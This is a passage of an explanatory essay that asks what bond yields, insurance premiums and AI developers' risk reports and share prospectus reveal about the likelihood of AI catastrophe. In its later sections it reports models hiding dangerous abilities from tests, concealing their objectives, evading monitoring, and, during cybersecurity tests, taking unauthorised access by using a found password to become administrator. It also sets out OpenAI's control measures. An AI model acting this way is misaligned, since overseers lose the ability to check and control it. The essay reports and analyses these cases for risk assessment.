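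Changes in rates may be more informative than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) looks at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI could transform the economy, they should learn something from a new model, and yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) should move.

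Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

With only 30 release dates, some of them days apart, the changes in yields could plausibly have been a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi tested for this in two ways. They picked random dates within the same calendar years 5,000 times and checked how often these produced changes as large as the real ones. They also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days.

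The study used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
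|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The evidence is suggestive at best for all releases together, but fairly strong for the 17 that brought forecasts closer. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount, a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.003). The longer window showed no clear pattern of this kind (p = 0.441).

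The result also held when the researchers dropped any single release, including one that came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. When they dropped certain pairs or trios of releases, yields still fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

### What could push yields down

Under Chow's formula, yields should rise if investors come to expect faster growth or a greater chance of extinction, and fall if they come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction. Using a γ of 2 and the yields on inflation-protected bonds, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered the right-hand side of the formula by 0.098 percentage points. That could be a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth (since 2 × 0.049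 = 0.098), or a mixture of the two.

The first reading is hard to believe once the effects of the releases are added up. Thirty falls of 0.098 percentage points total about 2.9 points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors in late 2022 would have had to put the yearly risk at 2.9% or more, which is higher than the entire long-term real interest rate at the time. The second reading isn't much easier to believe, because it implies that the releases together lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions restrictive, and discuss several other explanations.

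One explanation, from Maresca's later model, is that good news about AI makes shareholders richer while workers who hold safe bonds expect to earn less. Those workers save more, which lowers yields even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. A related explanation is that the gains go to wealthy people, who save a large share of them and put some of that into bonds. AI might also raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

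None of these easily explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. The Metaculus question may be a poor measure of bad news. Even around the 13 releases that moved its forecast date later, forecasters on another question slightly raised their probability of human-level AI by 2040. The type of model may also matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that another economist, Daniel Björkegren, built on their work and found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

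### The same price for doom and abundance

Suppose investors knew exactly how AI affected bond prices. They still couldn't use those prices to learn the probability of catastrophe. Let D be the chance that everyone is dead when a bond matures, and A the chance that AI has made everything so plentiful that nobody needs money. The bond is worthless in both cases, so its price today is

(1 − D − A) × its value if money still matters.

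The bond price falls by 5% if the chance of doom is 4% and the chance of abundance is 1%, or the reverse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that also combines the two outcomes. Karnofsky can win $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

Comparing the prices of two assets doesn't separate the two extremes. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day are both worthless in either extreme, so (1 − D − A) cancels out when one price is divided by the other. Andrews and Farboodi used this to show that a change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't fully explain how bond prices moved, because the ratio changed for long-dated bonds. Investors must also have revised their view of a future without either extreme, perhaps by expecting lower inflation. Shares don't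 separate the extremes any better, since dividends, like bond payments, have no value to people who are dead or have everything they want.

To distinguish catastrophe from abundance, traders would need an asset that is valuable in only one of them. A place in one of Hanson's shelters would qualify if the shelter worked.

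## Insurers and the price of AI risk

An insurance policy against AI disasters is another asset that is valuable in only one of the two extremes, because it pays only after a disaster. The insurer stakes its own capital. If it charges too little, claims wipe out its profits, and if it charges too much, customers go to a rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. A share above 90% means that they charged too little or had bad luck, and a share below 40% means that competitors can probably undercut them.

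Insurers mostly haven't set premiums for AI catastrophes. Such premiums would be valuable evidence, although even a carefully calculated premium isn't a probability.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover against damage by an AI system, or $10 billion in all. If each has a 0.3% chance of a full claim in a given year, the insurer expects to pay

0.003 × $10 billion = $30 million

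a year. If the chance is 3%, it expects to pay $300 million.

The expected loss doesn't depend on whether claims come separately or together, but the capital the insurer needs does. If claims are independent and each company has a 0.3% chance of one each year, the insurer gets about three claims a year, and more than ten in only about three years out of 10,000, so $100 million would almost always be enough. But if all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and one defect would hit them all, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of 333 and nothing in the others. It then needs a hundred times as much capital. Shared defects are a realistic worry because three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

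Investors want a return for putting that capital at risk. Insurers also add a charge for not knowing the probability, which Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, links to the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the truth is 3%. The customer buys from the cheapest, so the insurer that wins the business is the one that underestimated the risk most. Adding a margin to every quote protects against this. With expenses such as commissions and legal costs, the premium is roughly

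premium = (expected loss + uncertainty charge + capital × required return) / (1 − expenses as a share of premium).

The next table applies this to three insurers offering the $10 billion of cover. Each sets the uncertainty charge equal to the expected loss, needs an 8% return on capital and spends 15% of the premium on expenses. Insurers A and B also sell storm and fire cover, which can share the same capital, so they set aside only $5 billion for AI. Insurer C sets aside the full $10 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

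| $ million a year | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a claim | 0.3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Expected loss | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Uncertainty charge | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Return on capital | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Expenses | 81 | 176 | 152 |
| Premium | 541 | 1,176 | 1,012 |
| Premium as a share of cover | 5.4% | 11.8% | 10.1% |

Insurer B's estimate of the risk is ten times Insurer A's, but B charges only about twice as much. Insurer C agrees with A about the risk and charges nearly as much as B. Reading A's price as a probability would give 5.4%, 18 times A's actual estimate. To work out an insurer's estimate from its price, outsiders would need to know its capital, its required return and how cautious it is, and they rarely know all three.

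Real prices could well be in this range. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer leading AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

A price can also change much more than the risk does. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of terrorism cover. Insurers had previously covered terrorism in standard policies at no extra charge, so the old price was hardly an estimate of the risk. The new price reflected insurers' depleted capital as well as their fear of another attack.

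### Silent AI

Insurers now treat most AI risk as they treated terrorism before 2001. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that companies' ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies have covered AI losses because they didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues think these policies contain the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision.

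*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest account of the market. It cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market in London, whose organisers said the answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that underwriters of casualty insurance (mainly liability cover) had not yet contemplated AI liability (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Insurers therefore charge nothing for AI risk in these policies, but only because they have not calculated a charge.

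Insurers have started to remove the silent cover. In January 2026 ISO, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

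AIG obtained permission to use an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. In Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes says that nobody will know how widely insurers use the new wording until customers renew their policies.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad AI exclusions. He told investors in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI often just changes an existing danger, and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. He wasn't sure that any AI risk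 was entirely new to insurance.

Greenberg expects a mix of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies. Marsh and Chubb each take a position that suits their business. Marsh earns money by arranging cover for customers, while Chubb pays the claims and is among the insurers that have filed for exclusions.

### What outsiders can infer from an exclusion

If the 1,000 companies in the example will pay no more than $500 million in total, all three insurers will refuse to sell. An outsider then can't tell the insurer that puts the probability at 3% from the two that put it at 0.3%. A refusal shows only that the insurer would need to charge more than it thinks customers will pay.

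Insurers may also refuse coverage because they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. If half the customers have a 0.1% risk and half have 0.5%, an insurer that charges everyone for the average of 0.3% will lose the careful half, who find the price too high. The premium then doesn't cover the remaining customers, whose risk is 0.5%. Raising it may drive away the least risky of those who remain. This problem, called adverse selection, can close a market even when the average risk is low.

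The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two of the three concerned the difference in knowledge between customer and insurer and the size of the largest possible loss. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. The average loss is hard to estimate because losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

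Insurers probably added the exclusions more in response to lawsuits like these than out of fear of catastrophe. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. An insurer that thought AI could never kill a million people would still have reason to exclude defamation by chatbots. The exclusions are therefore very weak evidence that p(doom) is high, and the years of silent cover were equally weak evidence that it was low.

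### Specialist cover and its limits

A small specialist market prices AI risk. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds that rate. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for problems such as false output and poor performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit of their AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

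Munich Re's policies come closest to a scored forecast. Its underwriters have to predict how often a system will make mistakes, and they learn before the policy ends whether they were right. But accurately predicting error rates in mortgage screening, one of the tasks Munich Re insures, would be little evidence that they could predict disasters.

AI developers can buy somewhat more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That would pay for 0.3% of the damage in a $100 billion disaster, the financial threshold for a major harm event in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey. Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own funds and warns investors about uninsurable losses in its share prospectus.

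### Losses that the insurer never pays

An insurer's loss on a policy is the smallest of three amounts:

the damage, the policy limit, and the money the insurer has.

Under a policy with a $50 million limit, an insurer pays the same amount whether an AI system causes $100 million or $10 trillion in damage. The insurer has a reason to estimate how often damage will exceed $50 million, but not by how much.

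Insolvency weakens the incentive further. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion has sold $10 billion of cover, and all the claims would arrive together. If the chance of this is 3% a year, expected claims are $300 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $150 million because they can lose no more than $5 billion. They could therefore profit from a premium that is too low to cover expected claims. Trout adds that insurers entering a new market may underprice deliberately, to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do.

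Capital rules limit this behaviour, but they can also distort estimates. A common benchmark is the loss that an insurer expects to exceed only once in 250 years, a yearly chance of 0.4%. If an insurer held capital only against that loss, a $10 billion disaster with a yearly chance of 0.3% would require no capital, while the same disaster with a chance of 0.5% would require the full $10 billion. An insurer whose honest estimate was 0.5% would save a lot of money by settling on 0.3%, and nobody could prove the lower figure wrong.

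Much of the damage from a catastrophe also falls on people who have no claim on any insurer. Insurers paid for $32.5 billion of the roughly $80 billion in damage from the September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown.

Insurers, like traders, have no financial incentive to estimate the risk of human extinction accurately. They would never have to pay a claim on extinction cover, so competition would push its price towards the administrative cost of selling it, whatever they believed about the risk. State backing wouldn't restore the incentive, because governments couldn't pay after an existential disaster either, as Trout (2024) acknowledges in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

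### The nuclear precedent

Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. They would not cover the first commercial reactors, and most American utilities would not build without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and gave them federal backing. Insurers pooled their money in an organization that became American Nuclear Insurers. Today each operator has a private policy, all operators pay into a second layer of cover if one of them has an accident, and the government backs both layers.

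Liability for nuclear accidents is strict, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and exclusive, so only the operator has to pay. It is also capped. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the cap equals the maximum insurance available to the industry. Trout defends caps by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above a company's wealth, with matching insurance, is still better than no scheme. But premiums don't reflect damage above the cap. The government charged operators for its protection without estimating their risk. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so a careful operator and a careless one with identical reactors paid the same.

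The private pool's engineers inspect each nuclear plant and calculate a risk rating that can raise its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspection body, which suggests that inspections helped the insurers tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. However, all three groups of inspectors may look for the same faults and miss the same dangers, and there have been too few accidents to show whether badly rated plants have more accidents.

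Trout also makes the stronger claim that insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

The longer record is less favourable to the insurers' figure of one such accident per 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's reactors should have had about 50 by now, but they have had three core melts. By that count the figure was about 17 times too high, a much larger error than the Reactor Safety Study's. The comparison is imperfect because some core damage stops short of a melt and reactors may have become safer since 1981. The premiums may also have included charges for capital and uncertainty, in which case the insurers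 never believed accidents were that frequent. Either way, the nuclear pool is poor evidence that insurers can estimate the probability of a rare disaster.

American Nuclear Insurers also lacked the usual incentive not to overcharge. It had a monopoly on this cover and operators had to buy it, so charging too much did not send customers to a rival.

### Compulsory cover without claims data

Trout nevertheless wants to make insurance compulsory for leading AI developers. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose at most $20 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Competition may also favour the developers that most underestimate the danger, since they move fastest. A premium would turn a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill that developers would have to pay even if they thought the risk was small.

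In the 2025 paper, Trout proposes that a few developers each carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The cost could be higher because Trout expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool if they did not.

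The main reply is that insurers lack the data to set a sensible premium. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and made little effort to check their customers' security. AI also changes faster than claims data can accumulate. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year, so last year's claims came from much less capable systems. Trout and colleagues also suggest pricing cover partly by how well a customer's AI system performs in tests.

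Trout answers that a government agency would be just as ignorant of the risk, and that insurers can demand specific precautions without knowing exactly how large it is. They can also charge by the size of a company's operations, which at least makes rapid expansion more expensive. These are reasonable arguments that insurance would make developers more careful. They don't show that it would produce a good estimate, because a premium based on company size gives little information about how likely a disaster is.

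Insurers' past performance is mixed evidence on whether they can price AI risk accurately. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers $3 billion. Insurers did badly when they had not considered a danger, as with the September 2001 attacks and the lengthy COVID lockdowns. Trout concludes that they price risks fairly well once they have recognised them. AI catastrophe is now a recognised risk, but insurers have no records of past cases to draw on, as life insurers did with epidemics.

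CSIS makes four proposals to improve the market:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports and compulsory ones for severe cases.
- State and federal officials would agree how broad AI exclusions should be, and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, to pay only after insurers and the AI industry had paid their share.
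- Governments would license independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the research. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once shopped around for favourable credit ratings. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that proposed laws would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs this much help, because insurance policies already pay some AI claims and dedicated cover is likely to develop as it did for cyber risks.

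The database would mainly make premiums more accurate, because insurers could finally count how often common failures occur. It would help less with catastrophes, for the same reason that a market on small accidents helps less with them.

Other proposals aim to produce estimates before any disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government describe specific AI disasters and ask insurers what each would cost, as it already does for terrorism. This would produce estimates of damage but not of probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance, so an insurer's bankruptcy can't prevent payment. The buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. However, the extra interest would include a reward for bearing risk, as a premium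 does, and the buyers could lose no more than they had put in.

For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on a regular survey of experts, including experts who work for the developers. No insurer would have money at stake in these estimates. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk above 1%, but the experts predicted on average that only 20% would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Like reciprocal scoring, the method can score answers without a disaster having to occur. Because developers would gain from understating the danger, Trout suggests that the government could ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

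## What AI developers say about the risk of their own models

A survey that left out developers would exclude the people who know the models best. Developers work with a model for months before its release and are the first to learn when it misbehaves, but they also sell the models whose risks they assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish assessments of their models and mostly give the results in words rather than numbers.

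### Capability tests and thresholds

The three companies follow much the same procedure. They list the harms that worry them, define the abilities a model would need to contribute to each, test for those abilities, add safeguards, and then judge in writing whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other promises developers share, such as halting deployment or development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

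OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It counts a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. (The company's older Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. For loss of control, the tiers are roughly these:

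| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Has about the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many methods of detection |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

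The third tier is hard to test for because one of its criteria is that monitoring can't detect what the model does. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects to change them.

OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. How much a reassuring result is worth depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test clears 80% of harmless models but also 10% of dangerous ones. (These figures are invented.) If the test clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

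(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 3.0%.

If models learn to hide the ability, so that the test clears half of the dangerous ones, the same result leaves a chance of

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 13.5%.

The developer would see an identical test result in both cases.

OpenAI states that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, but the framework contains no such estimate. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed one, it has sometimes acted as if the model had. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can infer little about the probability from it, since nobody can rule out an ability that a model has a 1% or a 60% chance of having.

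The framework requires a record of the foreseeable conditions under which a justification "may no longer hold", which is the closest it comes to testing its own judgements. One such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards. Outsiders could use these conditions to see when a judgement had failed, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them.

The people who make the final decision on safeguards also have a stake in the product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes "critical capability levels" in words and sets alert thresholds below them, so that tests give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

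### What "very low" could mean

Anthropic has come closer to stating a level of risk. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this judgment on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, on limits to the model's ability to hide its actions, and on the company's monitoring. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has committed it to publishing risk reports regularly.

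Other fields define such phrases with numbers, and their definitions vary. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5% to 20%. Climate scientists on the UN's panel use it for anything under 10%. Aviation regulators reserve "extremely improbable" for about one failure in a billion flight hours. Anthropic presumably didn't mean a 15% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but its phrase could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and forecasters can't score it.

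The sabotage report calls the risk "very low" without giving a number, which makes it harder to compare with what Anthropic's staff say. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade does not necessarily contradict the report, because it concerned future superintelligence from any developer, while the report covered one existing model and one kind of danger.

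Small risks from many models can also add up to a large one. Suppose the world's developers release 100 powerful models over ten years, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Each risk report could truthfully call its model's risk very low. If the risk is more like one in a million per model, the total for the decade is only 0.01%, and the reports would be evidence against Hubinger's view. Readers can't choose between these interpretations without a numerical risk estimate, which the developer left out.

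### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and other dangerous installations have long written them. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes the argument harder to complete than in aviation or nuclear power.

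OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training would hold the managers in charge of a training run accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Several senior managers, such as a research head, a safety head and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

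A veto helps most if the reviewers notice different things. If each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one does. If all three rely on the same briefing and miss the same things, the chance is 50%.

Holding managers accountable for incidents encourages them to estimate risk accurately, at least for dangers that appear within a review period. When nobody can check a safety case against events, managers are rewarded for convincing the reviewers. In a 2014–15 forecasting tournament, people judged on their reasoning became more persuasive but not more accurate. A manager who wants to start a training run has a stronger motive to persuade than those volunteers had.

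Safety cases are easier to check when they make claims about controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, during research, OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitors find that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

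Engineers can test the 35-second limit as often as they like. If 3,000 realistic trials all succeed, they can be about 95% confident that the halt fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. This would replace one guess in a risk model with a measurement, but it wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, because a capable AI model might do its damage before anyone ordered a halt, or behave differently during a drill.

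### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Misleading people in a prospectus is unusually risky under American law, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who buy shares in the offering sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

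*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 69,800 words to describe its risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also acknowledges this concern "within our organization". The passages that reporters quoted from the filing give no probability for any of these risks, though Nolan's article includes Dario Amodei's personal estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity.

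| Statement | What it is about | Stated risk | What a misstatement could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Future superintelligence | Over 10% that everyone dies within a decade | Reputation, perhaps a job |
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Criticism from outside reviewers |
| Prospectus, October 2026 | Advanced AI in general | "Catastrophic or existential risks", with no probability | Lawsuits by shareholders |

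Legal liability gives a company good reason to mention a danger but little reason to quantify it. If Anthropic had put the risk at 1% in its prospectus and 10% in an internal email, shareholders would have had an obvious case against it. A statement about what AI "could" do is almost impossible to prove false. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that a prospectus that played down the danger would contradict a serving head of alignment science who had spoken publicly under his own name. The phrase "within our organization" avoids that problem by disclosing employees' fears, so investors can hardly claim that Anthropic hid them.

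The law is better at getting companies to disclose things that have already happened. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, a US appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing an event as only a possibility after it has occurred. Anthropic's prospectus gives details of past incidents in which four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight.

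Anthropic's statements about measurement are the most useful for judging its other statements. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company warns that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that progress could even move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". This is the second case in the testing example, where the test result stays the same but becomes weaker evidence. A future risk report that again concluded "very low" would deserve less confidence than the 2025 report,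 unless the tests had improved as fast as the models.

Anthropic also warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". This describes the size of the loss, and would be true however likely or unlikely the incident was. It matters to investors because the company would have to pay whatever its insurers didn't. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic has also given indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

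Readers disagree about whether the prospectus exaggerates or understates the danger. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The omission is unsurprising, because a company writes a prospectus to tell investors how they could lose money, and it can fully meet that duty without estimating how many other people its product might kill.

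### Reasons to say more and reasons to say less

Developers can lose large sums by making statements that worry investors or by delaying a model. At the $2 trillion valuation discussed before Anthropic's offering, a statement that lowered the company's share price by 1% would cost its owners $20 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. Holding back a model for four more weeks of tests would cost about $500 million if it reduced revenue over that time by a tenth. Mowshowitz also reports that growth slowed that quarter, partly because rivals had better models, and a delay does the most damage in those conditions.

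Anthropic's plan for investors strengthens the incentive to understate risk. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business is having AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Hubinger fears this process. An employee who reported that it was too dangerous to continue would be telling shareholders that the main source of future growth had to stop.

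Developers also have incentives to give high estimates. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and Ortutay observes that the enormous risk, combined with the enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Anthropic's reputation for caution also attracts business customers and safety researchers. Warning of a danger is easier than taking precautions against it, because a company can mention the danger in a prospectus without delaying anything. Many of these incentives apply to general statements about AI, while the pressure to reassure is strongest for a particular model just before its release. This would lead developers to give alarming interviews and publish calm risk reports even if nobody lied.

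Anthropic has tried to weaken the financial pressure through its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit and against the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. But the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Most of the founders and employees presumably own shares.

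If only one developer reports a high risk, it may lose customers to the others. This probably explains some of developers' support for rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic has told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Rules like these can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, so supporting them doesn't prove that a company expects a disaster.

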